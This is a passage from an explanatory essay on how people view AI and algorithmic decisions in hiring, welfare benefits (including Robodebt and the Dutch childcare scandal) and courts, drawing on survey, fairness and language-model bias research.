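| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

Human involvement thus mattered to job seekers about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, and the small difference could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the effects as rates of exchange, so the result does not show that a typical job seeker would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants in exchange for a human decision. If half of all job seekers cared only about having a human and the other half only about errors, the experiment would find two effects of equal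 size, though nobody would trade one for the other.

People's reasons for wanting a human are also unclear. If they mainly wanted someone to catch mistakes, the effect of including a human should grow as the AI makes more of them, but it was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. Including a human also raised a system's chances by 25.7 points when the human saw only applicants who had passed the AI's screening, and so couldn't help anyone the AI had wrongly rejected.

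Wang and colleagues think job seekers partly value fair procedures for their own sake, much as people value a hearing even when it has little influence on the result. That fits the evidence, but the job seekers may also not have thought through what the human would do. They were choosing between imaginary systems, and no feature came with a drawback, such as a week's wait for the human.

### Women and minority applicants

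Women may have a particular reason to prefer an algorithm, since many have experienced discrimination by humans. Pethig and Krönung ran three studies with 1,107 participants for *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* and found that women were more willing to let an algorithm evaluate them when the alternative was a man than when it was a woman. An important reason was that they saw the algorithm as more objective than the human. The human alternative also mattered in the Exeter survey, where people worried less about AI if they had first thought about human recruiters.

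*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) found signs of the same preference among applicants for technology jobs. Using AI in recruitment narrowed the gap between the shares of men and women who completed their applications. A survey suggested that this was because women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators.

Their second field experiment studied the evaluators, who tended to rate women lower than men. The gap closed when evaluators could see the applicants' AI scores. Avery and colleagues report that, in some cases, AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. They also calculate that the AI tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it led to less gender diversity than recruitment without AI.

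Other kinds of automation can put women off. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,296 people who applied for technology jobs in the United States. Some only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested, and 85% did. Others had to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and only 40% completed this step. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete it, but there was no such gap when people only had to click a link. A small group of 94 people were invited to a live video interview with a human, and 68% took part.

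This result apparently reflects dislike of the recorded interview much more than dislike of AI evaluation. The researchers also varied whether applicants read that an AI or the hiring team would evaluate their recording, and reading that it would be an AI lowered completion by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with imaginary applications, participants expected more competition in recorded interviews because they thought a company would invite more candidates to them. They also saw the process as less fair.

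The AI scored women and applicants from racial groups underrepresented in the industry, mostly Black and Hispanic Americans, higher than professional recruiters did. It worked from transcripts alone, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. On a shortlist based on the AI's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of applicants from these minorities was over 7 points higher. A company that automated both the interview and the shortlisting could therefore lose women at the interview and then favour those who remained. The recorded interview didn't deter minority applicants more than it deterred others.

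People who have experienced discrimination don't necessarily see algorithms as a solution. In Moritz and Wehner's *Justice Evaluations of Algorithmic Management* (2026), which concerns managers, not recruiters, people associated human discrimination with favouritism and algorithmic discrimination with biased data and opacity.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the Philippine experiment and the American one is what the AI was allowed to do. In the Philippines, a human made the decision on every applicant, whichever interviewer the applicant chose. The American job seekers compared systems in which a human decided with systems in which the AI decided alone. The same person could be happy to talk to Anna and still insist that a human make the decision. This fits the review by Zehnle and colleagues, which found that people were less averse to AI with limited autonomy.

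We know much less about how real applicants respond when AI has the final say. The experiment with recorded interviews comes closer to testing this than the Philippine one, because some applicants knew that an AI would evaluate them. Knowing this hardly affected whether they continued. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) examined 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none establishing that AI could safely make final hiring decisions.

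People may therefore object to an AI evaluator in a survey and still apply for the job. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5, but rated the legitimacy of such hiring at only 2.85. An employer that measures approval of AI hiring by counting applications will probably overestimate it.

But people aren't always more willing to accept AI in practice than in surveys. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers, in which about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would match them with employers. Participation was higher when humans did the matching and when job seekers weren't told who did it. The researchers link the drop to how much competition people expect. As with recorded interviews, some people may avoid AI because they think it lets in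 more rivals, rather than because they distrust its judgment.

Convenience also made applicants in the Philippine study more likely to choose AI, much as better offers did in Bambauer and Risch's survey. Anna was available at once, whereas the American job seekers compared systems that did not differ in speed. To find out how much people like an AI interviewer for its own sake, a company would have to offer both interviewers at the same time of day.

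Attitudes to AI also differ between the countries. Only 19% of the surveyed Philippine applicants expected AI to affect them negatively at work, while Wang and colleagues cite polling in which American workers were more worried than hopeful. This difference can't be the main explanation, since 65% of the pessimists in the Philippines also chose the AI. The type of job may matter more. A short, standard interview for an entry-level call centre job leaves little room for a personal impression, but someone applying for a senior post may want to meet their future boss and ask questions that a voice agent can't answer.

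In all these studies, people who disliked AI could look for another employer. In Florida State University's *FSU economics professor studying AI's impact on hiring* (2026), Reshidi says that "adoption has moved faster than the evidence", particularly on what happens when a whole industry adopts these systems. If every call centre in Manila used similar AI screening, an applicant wrongly rejected by one system might be rejected by all the others, and someone who wanted a human to assess them would have nowhere else to apply.

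## Welfare benefits and other government decisions

Unlike job applicants who dislike an employer's AI, people who need a welfare benefit can't apply elsewhere. A wrong decision may leave them unable to pay the rent or force them to repay money they were entitled to.

An agency that pays benefits can automate several kinds of decision. It decides who is eligible, for instance by checking whether a person's income is below a limit. It calculates how much to pay, which may change every fortnight with the person's earnings. It looks for fraud, often by scoring each claim for risk and sending the highest-scoring claims to an investigator. When it thinks it has overpaid someone, it calculates a debt and collects it.

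A wrong refusal costs the claimant money, while a wrong approval costs taxpayers. A mistaken fraud flag may do little harm if an official quickly clears the claim, but a lot if the agency stops payments while it investigates. If the agency mistakenly says someone owes it money, the debt can be especially hard to fight, because the person may need payslips from years ago to disprove it.

### A week sooner, with more wrongful denials

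Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, studied how much accuracy people would give up for speed. In their first survey, 987 Americans considered 36 versions of an AI program that handles benefit applications. Public servants took eight weeks on average. The program was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. Participants rated their preference for each version on a scale from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program").

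On average, a gain of one week made up for 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections. In a British survey of 1,462 people about Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes, it made up for 5 points. If 1,000 eligible people apply, the American rate means that 24 of them wrongly get nothing so that everyone's decision comes a week sooner:

weeks saved per wrongful denial (US) = 1,000 / 24 ≈ 42

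weeks saved per wrongful denial (UK) = 1,000 / 50 = 20

These rates show only which changes cancel each other out, not that people would accept the program. When the program was just as fast and accurate as public servants, the average British answer was 45.4, slightly in favor of the public servants, which is mild algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

People may also have misread the percentages. If public servants wrongly reject 30% of applicants, "10% more" could mean 33% or 40%. In a third experiment, 800 Americans saw the exact rates and chose between pairs of AI programs. Public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of applicants. Participants tolerated an increase of about 0.2% in wrongful rejections for each 1% cut in waiting time. At that rate, cutting the wait by half, or four weeks, would justify a 10% increase in wrongful rejections, from 30% to 33%. That is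 less than one percentage point a week, which is much stricter than in either survey. A government that quoted the British figure of 5 points as the increase the public would accept for faster decisions would be relying heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

In both surveys, claimants were less willing than other people to let the AI decide. The researchers also asked some participants to guess how the other group would answer, and paid the British ones a few pence for each accurate guess.

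| Difference, in points on the 100-point scale | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' own answers, compared with non-claimants' own answers | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants, compared with claimants' real answers | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants, compared with non-claimants' real answers | −4.8 | −0.9 |

The gap between the groups is modest, and many claimants were keener on the AI than many non-claimants. But non-claimants underestimated the gap. In the American survey, their guesses about claimants were about as high as their own answers, as if they had assumed that claimants shared their views. In the British survey, they needed to adjust their own answers by 5.7 points to match the claimants' but adjusted by only about 1.5, even with money at stake. British claimants, guessing about non-claimants, adjusted by nearly 5. American claimants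 did little better than American non-claimants, so the evidence that claimants understand the majority better comes mostly from Britain.

The researchers also found no clear evidence that British non-claimants guessed better if they had received other benefits in the past, knew claimants, or expected to claim soon.

In the third experiment, claimants gave slightly less weight to accuracy than non-claimants did, and only about half as much weight to speed. This is evidence against the explanation that claimants object because they fear wrongful denials more. Dong and colleagues suspect that claimants care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. For example, claimants may want to be able to explain an unusual situation to somebody, but the experiment didn't test this.

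### When officials are of another race

According to the theory of representative bureaucracy, people view public services more favourably when officials share their background. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, applied this theory to automation and found that Black citizens viewed it more favourably when the human officials did not represent them. In *Humans or Machines*, a conference paper on the same question, participants read a mock news story about a city that wants to stop drivers from running a red light, using either a police officer or a camera.

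An officer may be prejudiced about whom to stop, which is a reason to prefer a traffic camera. But traffic offences are an easier case for automation than disability claims, and a later experiment on administrative decisions was less clear. Members of racial minorities preferred minority officials to AI, but had no clear preference between AI and officials from outside their group. An agency that minorities distrust might therefore gain more from hiring minority officials than from automating.

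### What national surveys ask

There is fairly little research on government decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which 21 concerned public administration.

The most detailed figures on benefits come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents run with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. Only 18% had heard of using AI to assess eligibility for benefits. While 47% thought it would be beneficial, 59% were concerned about it. Concern was up from 44% two years earlier, though the two samples are not fully comparable. Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned, but the survey included only 198 of them.

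Respondents could also tick specific benefits and concerns from a list. More of them ticked that AI would "be less likely than welfare officers to discriminate against some groups" (39%) than ticked the opposite (14%). But 35% expected AI to be less accurate than welfare officers, compared with 23% who expected it to be more accurate, and 60% thought it would be less able to take account of individual circumstances. Many people in Britain seem to see such a system as impartial but still not want it, like the job applicants who called the AI impartial but chose the HR manager.

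Across all uses of AI, 65% said they would be more comfortable if people could appeal its decisions. But Dong and colleagues told some of their British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant, and those participants believed it but were not clearly more willing to let the AI decide. People may tick a safeguard on a list because it sounds sensible, even if it would not change what they choose.

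Frey and Thomas, in *Smarter social protection for stronger social protection*, report a 2024 survey in 27 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On average, 40% agreed that governments' use of AI "to help process and approve applications" helps people who use public benefits, and 25% disagreed. This wording covers both AI that helps an official and AI that approves a claim, and many people would judge the two differently. The survey also asked everyone, including people who had never claimed benefits, what is good for claimants, which the non-claimants in Dong and colleagues' surveys misjudged.

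A year later, people in OECD countries rated their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). Of these people, 43% were confident that services would be better tailored to individual needs, but only 35% were confident that treatment would be fair and unbiased. The share who were not confident of any of the six outcomes was 35% overall and 40% among people who felt they might face discrimination.

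This seems to conflict with Miller and Keiser's finding and with the evidence that people who expect prejudice are more interested in algorithms. But participants in those experiments compared a machine with a human who might treat them badly, while the OECD question mentions no human. Someone who distrusts the government has little reason to trust a government-owned machine, but may still prefer it to a hostile official.

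The most recent American figures, which don't cover benefits, come from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a report on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45–54% wanted no AI at all.

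People can be much more favourable to an AI tool that doesn't make decisions. The British research foundation Nesta held workshops with 137 people on a program that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings, and 74% concluded that its benefits outweighed its risks. In Nesta's separate poll of 2,050 adults, 41% said AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. The workshop participants had also spent over three hours on the subject, which may explain some of the difference.

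### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had long compared what benefit recipients said they earned with what the tax office had on record. When the figures didn't match, an official could look for an explanation. Officials investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year.

A programme commonly called "Robodebt" replaced these reviews. According to Services Australia, which now runs the benefits system, the programme started as a pilot in early 2015, moved online in September 2016 and went through several versions. A computer compared the two sets of figures for years going back to 2010. If they differed, the agency asked the person to account for the difference, for example by entering old pay details online. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find the records, the system could spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from that. The agency could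 then send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

Spreading income evenly, or "income averaging", goes wrong when earnings change during the year. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earns nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The calculation is then:

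averaged income = 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

supposed debt = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

She owes nothing, but the agency demands A$5,850 unless she can prove what she earned and when. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method was particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. It also failed the many people needing benefits who work irregular hours.

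The programme required nothing that would now be called AI. The computer matched records, averaged incomes and calculated debts, often without an official examining the evidence. Officials and ministers decided that an average was sufficient proof and that recipients had to disprove it. BTW Media notes that agencies had used averaging before, and that the important changes were the scale and who had to supply the evidence.

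In November 2014, lawyers told the Department of Social Services that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. But in January 2015, that department mentioned in a briefing to its minister that the law might need to be changed.

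Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaged income. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the government kept using the same formula to raise debts against other people. The programme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

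That was five years after the legal advice. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$750 million of it. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, began in 2022 and concluded that the government's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which published its report on them more than six years after the averaging had stopped.

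### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. The OECD attributes the scandal over this allowance to an AI system. It says the algorithm disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background and led to 26,000 families being wrongly accused of fraud. The OECD's account leaves out much of what officials did.

From 2013, a risk model scored applications, using whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as one input. The model selected applications for checking but did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand without knowing why the model had selected them, which may have encouraged them to assume that something was wrong. Other cases started without the model. When officials suspected a childminding agency, they sometimes stopped the allowance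 for all the parents who used it before establishing whether any of them had done something wrong.

The harshest part was a repayment rule that humans had chosen. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the tax authority reclaimed the entire allowance for the year. A parent who was €500 short could owe €10,000. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and so denied them an affordable payment plan. Under a milder rule, a parent whom the model wrongly selected would have faced an unpleasant check, but probably not financial ruin.

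Appeals did little to help parents for years, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents in 2017. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Some of the wrongful accusations dated from before the risk model existed, so the total of 26,000 families doesn't show how many the model selected.

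### A majority that doesn't bear the errors

A government that wants to automate benefits can easily find majority support among people whom its mistakes will never affect. Suppose that one adult in five claims benefits, and that 65% of non-claimants but only 40% of claimants approve of a new system. Overall approval is then:

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%

A minister could truthfully say that most of the public supports the system even if most claimants oppose it. Dong and colleagues found smaller differences than this, but a national average would not show a large difference either. Non-claimants pay for the system and have a legitimate say in what it costs. They are in a weaker position to judge how many wrongful denials to accept for faster decisions, because they gain from the savings while the wrongly denied claimants lose money.

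Asking claimants separately is better, but may not be enough. Robodebt's formula caused little trouble for people who earned the same amount all year, but a great deal for students and casual workers. If nine claimants in ten get a quicker answer and the tenth gets a false debt, most claimants may be satisfied too. An agency therefore has to check for errors as well as ask for opinions. Australia could have taken past cases with complete payslips, calculated each debt by averaging, and compared the result with what the person owed.

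Even a system that claimants never asked for can be stopped before it does harm on this scale. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a city's fraud detection program that disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents. The city suspended the program after advocacy groups, lawyers and researchers criticized it.

Claimants may also welcome some kinds of automation. Across the 27 countries Frey and Thomas describe, only 28% of people thought applying for benefits would be simple and quick. A few governments already use linked records to enrol eligible people without an application. Such a system could mistakenly pay people who aren't entitled, at taxpayers' expense. Dong and colleagues varied only the number of wrongful denials, so their results can't show whether claimants would object to a program more likely to overpay.

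## Whether trust in algorithmic judges is deserved

Surveys can't settle whether a court or agency should defer to an algorithmic judge, because people can approve of an inaccurate one or object to an accurate one. Deference would be justified if the algorithm made fewer errors than the humans it replaced, if those errors didn't fall mainly on one group, if similar cases got similar results, and if somebody could find and correct the errors. An algorithm can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The loan program that refused everyone who had recently moved was consistent, for example, but it refused reliable borrowers from one group much more often than others. An algorithm only has to do better on these conditions than human judges, who often fail them too.

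### Bail decisions and risk scores

Some of the strongest evidence for algorithms comes from a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. The judges had to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be rearrested, so the researchers could compare their decisions with predictions. They trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. The algorithm could have cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026).

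Such a simulation has to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. These defendants may differ from released ones with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as a gang tattoo. The court assigned cases to judges at random, so Kleinberg and colleagues could compare lenient judges with strict ones. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the behaviour of those people shows roughly what the strict judge's jailed defendants would have done. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

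The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk rather than focusing on the most dangerous defendants. Even an algorithm trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without their lapses.

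But courts mostly use much simpler tools than the one in this simulation. The Public Safety Assessment, for instance, adds up points for nine factors. Researchers usually measure such tools by the "area under the curve", or AUC. If we pick one defendant who later reoffended and one who didn't, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the first a higher score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. In a review of six tools used before trial, AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools are useful but far from reliable for any one person.

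When another team compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with judges' own decisions, the tool misclassified more defendants and was unnecessarily harsh. The tools in use may therefore not achieve what Kleinberg and colleagues showed an algorithm could. A later analysis of the same data suggests delegating only some decisions to an algorithm. Replacing judges' decisions where they made systematic mistakes was clearly an improvement, but whether replacing all their decisions helped depended on how one weighed the harm of crime against the harm of jail.

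These accuracy figures also depend on what counts as reoffending. Many studies count new arrests, which depend on the police as well as the defendant. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will arrest its residents more often for the same behaviour, and a tool that gives those residents higher scores will look accurate. Failure to appear in court is a better test because it doesn't depend on where the police patrol.

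### Equal accuracy and unequal false alarms

Most of the 11 studies in the same review of pretrial tools found similar accuracy across racial groups, while three found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that these studies mainly checked whether people labelled high-risk reoffend equally often in each group, a standard called predictive parity. A tool can meet this standard and still wrongly label many more people as high-risk in one group than in another.

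Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people reoffend in group A but only 200 in group B. In each group, 60% of the people the tool labels high-risk reoffend, and it labels 60% of all reoffenders high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffended | 300 | 120 |
| Labelled high-risk but harmless | 200 | 80 |
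| All harmless people | 500 | 800 |
| Share of harmless people wrongly labelled | 40% | 10% |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly labelled in group A as in the other group. The designer could equalise these error rates, but then the same label would imply a different chance of reoffending in each group. No imperfect tool can avoid both problems when the groups reoffend at different rates. The same is true of a human judge's predictions, although a judge's errors are harder to count.

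### Human judges under the same tests

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though the courts had assigned the cases at random. Other researchers found that judges were more likely to decide a case one way if they had just decided the other way, as if they thought a run of similar decisions had to end. In experiments with invented cases, judges have been biased against people from other groups and influenced by irrelevant numbers.

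Judges also describe their own reasoning inaccurately. They say they weigh many factors when they set bail, but in one study they relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. In another, a rule with just two factors best described how 75.5% of the participants decided.

Some of the disagreement between judges comes from different values rather than error. A strict judge accepts jailing more harmless people to release fewer dangerous ones, and a lenient judge makes the opposite choice. Better predictions wouldn't resolve this, because the two judges disagree about which mistake is worse. But the defendant's outcome still depends on the luck of which judge they get.

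The most famous finding about judges is also one of the most doubtful. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Many people concluded that hunger makes judges harsh. Critics replied that the cases weren't heard in random order, because prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Favourable rulings also take longer, and Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that much of the pattern could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break. The asylum studies are better evidence of arbitrary justice because their cases were randomly assigned.

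### Language models and the letter of the law

Unlike a risk score, which predicts one event, a language model can read a case file and write a ruling. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and how consistent the lower court's decision was with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students responded much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

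*Silicon Formalism*, the 2026 follow-up, compared how human judges and AI models decided which state's law applied to a car accident. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. This result is impressive but covers one narrow, technical question. The experiment counted departures from the law as written as errors, but where the law is flexible, a judge who departs from its most obvious reading may be using discretion the law allows.

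Indifference to sympathy is a strength in some cases but not others. Most people would be uneasy if a war criminal's appeal succeeded because he was likeable. They might also be uneasy if a court read a lease strictly and evicted a family because a bank's mistake made their payment a day late. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, examined this conflict in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared three language models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced the rules against what seemed just. The models largely disregarded justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the law when instructed to decide by what was just. Their answers also varied much less than the humans' answers. One sentence in the instructions could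 therefore decide whether the family keeps its home, and would affect everyone in the same position.

There is also evidence that models write good legal answers. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that sixteen law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This makes it hard to argue that language models don't know enough law. But a trial judge also has to work out what happened, often from witnesses who contradict each other, and these questions didn't test that.

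### Details that should make no difference

If a court would give a man four years in prison, it should give a woman four years for the same crime in the same circumstances. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models meet this standard. The researchers made 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese court documents by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court had broadcast the trial online. They then asked 16 models to sentence the defendants. They left out cases in which Chinese law makes the changed detail relevant.

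In the main test of 15 models, changing a detail altered the result in more than 15% of documents on average. Fourteen of the models showed more systematic bias than chance would explain. The biases often matched those researchers had found among human judges in China. For instance, where gender made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences, and where rural registration made a difference, rural defendants got longer ones.

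The more accurate models were also more biased. Accuracy here means closeness to the sentences human judges had given, so a model that imitates the judges better will also imitate their prejudices better. None of the models imitated the judges well. On average, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *JustEva*, turned the method into a tool that courts and developers can use. They tried it on three models and found that changing an irrelevant detail changed the result for 13–14% of documents. Between 27 and 30 details had a statistically significant effect on each model's sentences, whereas chance would explain at most ten. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, because with so many documents a test can detect a difference of a few days in prison as well as one of a few years.

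Most of the models in both studies were small or medium-sized, and nearly all lacked the step-by-step reasoning that is now standard. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But Hu and colleagues found that newer and larger models were no fairer than older and smaller ones, so courts shouldn't assume that progress has solved the problem.

Similar biases appear outside criminal law. BriefGlance's *The Unseen Judges* (2026) reports that Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem compared over 43,000 simulated decisions by five models with about a thousand people's answers. The decisions included whether to lend money to a small business and how far to trust a babysitter. Models and humans both favoured people who seemed competent, honest and kind. But when two people differed only in age, religion or gender, the models often treated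 them differently, especially where money was involved. In the team's paper, *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), the size and direction of these effects varied between models. Dover says the models' biases were sometimes stronger than people's, and more predictable.

High average accuracy can also hide unreliable answers. Suppose a court tests a model once on each of a thousand cases and the model gets 97% right. Some of those correct answers may depend on how the case file was worded, and the court would find this out only by repeating the test with slightly reworded files.

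The sentencing results are compatible with the perfect consistency in the car accident experiment because a rule determined the answer there. A sentence for theft can be anything within a range of years, so irrelevant details can influence it. A court therefore can't infer from a model's record on legal questions that it will be fair when it sets punishments.

### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 cases a year. Its officials get 10% of them wrong, and an AI system would get 6% wrong. One claimant in ten belongs to a minority whose work histories are unusual. The officials make mistakes equally often in both groups, but half of the AI's mistakes would be in the minority's cases.

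| Wrong decisions | Officials | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (9,000 cases) | 900 (10%) | 300 (3.3%) |
| Minority (1,000 cases) | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Everyone (10,000 cases) | 1,000 (10%) | 600 (6%) |

The AI makes 400 fewer mistakes in total, but a minority claimant is three times as likely to get a wrong decision as before. The minority's error rate under the AI is:

minority's error rate = 6% × (minority's share of the AI's errors) / (minority's share of cases)

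In this example, the minority's error rate is 6% × 0.5 / 0.1 = 30%. The minority is worse off whenever that rate is above 10%, which means more than 100 of the AI's 600 errors fall on its members. A system can therefore have a much lower overall error rate and still harm a small group, and an agency that publishes only the overall rate would not reveal this.

The AI makes 600 fewer wrong decisions about people in the majority and 200 more about people in the minority. Someone who counts every mistake equally will prefer the AI, unless they come to think a mistake against a minority claimant is more than three times as bad as one against a majority claimant. That might be true if the minority is poorer and losing a benefit means eviction. Others will object that nobody should bear a much higher risk of error so that other people can have a lower one.

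The AI's unequal errors aren't always a reason to keep the officials, who may be biased too. If 400 of the officials' 1,000 mistakes concerned the minority, the error rate for the minority would already be 40%, and the AI would be better for both groups.

### The same mistake everywhere

The table doesn't account for appeals, which could leave the officials with fewer uncorrected mistakes than the AI even though they make more at first. Suppose everyone who gets a wrong decision appeals, and a second official, who also makes mistakes in 10% of cases, decides the case afresh. If the two officials' mistakes are unrelated, 100 of the 1,000 wrong decisions remain. If the agency instead runs the same AI on the same files again, it will probably get the same answers, and all 600 of the AI's wrong decisions will remain.

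Statisticians call mistakes that tend to occur together correlated errors. Human errors are correlated too, because officials share training and prejudices. But the second official would have to repeat 60% of the first one's mistakes for the two to do as badly as the AI. The agency could avoid the problem by sending appeals against the AI's decisions to a human. If the human really decided afresh, only 60 wrong decisions would remain, though half would still concern the minority.

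An appeal to a different company's model may not catch the first model's mistake, because both models might make it. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models from six developers about quantities that courts might have to judge, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers were mostly within the range of the people's answers but varied less. The researchers explain that independently built models can give strikingly similar answers because developers train them in similar ways and on much of the same text from the web.

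On other questions, models differ. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), researchers had nine models translate European Union laws into formal logic. The models were evenly split on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for the police, which legal commentators also disagree about. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a model has become a legal judgment, because models differ on whether a contract is a promise one ought to keep or gives one the option of paying damages instead. Rizner works for a company that sells legal AI, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If courts use different models, the result may depend on which court hears the case, as it now depends on the judge. Using the same model in every court would make results more equal, but every court would then repeat that model's mistakes.

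Correlated errors are at least easier to correct than unrelated human mistakes once somebody has found them. If 300 wrong decisions have the same cause, the agency can fix it, search its records for everyone affected and reopen their cases. Researchers can also run a program again with one detail changed, which is impossible with a judge who has already seen the case. But errors still go uncorrected if the agency doesn't look for them or, like the Australian government with Robodebt, ignores the ones that come to light.

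### Whose aims a machine serves

A program has no personal motives, but people decide what it should predict, what data it learns from and how it turns a prediction into a decision. Each of these choices can serve someone's interests.

A county that buys a bail program to estimate each defendant's risk of reoffending has to decide whether "high risk" starts at, say, 20% or 45%. Officials who fear headlines about a released murderer may choose 20%, which would send more harmless people to jail. The program then applies the same limit to everyone without malice, but the limit protects the officials. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that where to set it is a question of values that can't be settled with data.

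Commercial pressure can have a similar effect without anyone asking for biased rulings. The American Arbitration Association already has an AI platform for settling disputes, and other suppliers may follow. A supplier's customers might be companies that each face thousands of complaints a year. A consumer would use the service once, while a company that disliked the results could switch to another supplier. If the supplier tests several versions of its program and keeps the one that loses the fewest customers, it may end up with one that favours companies.

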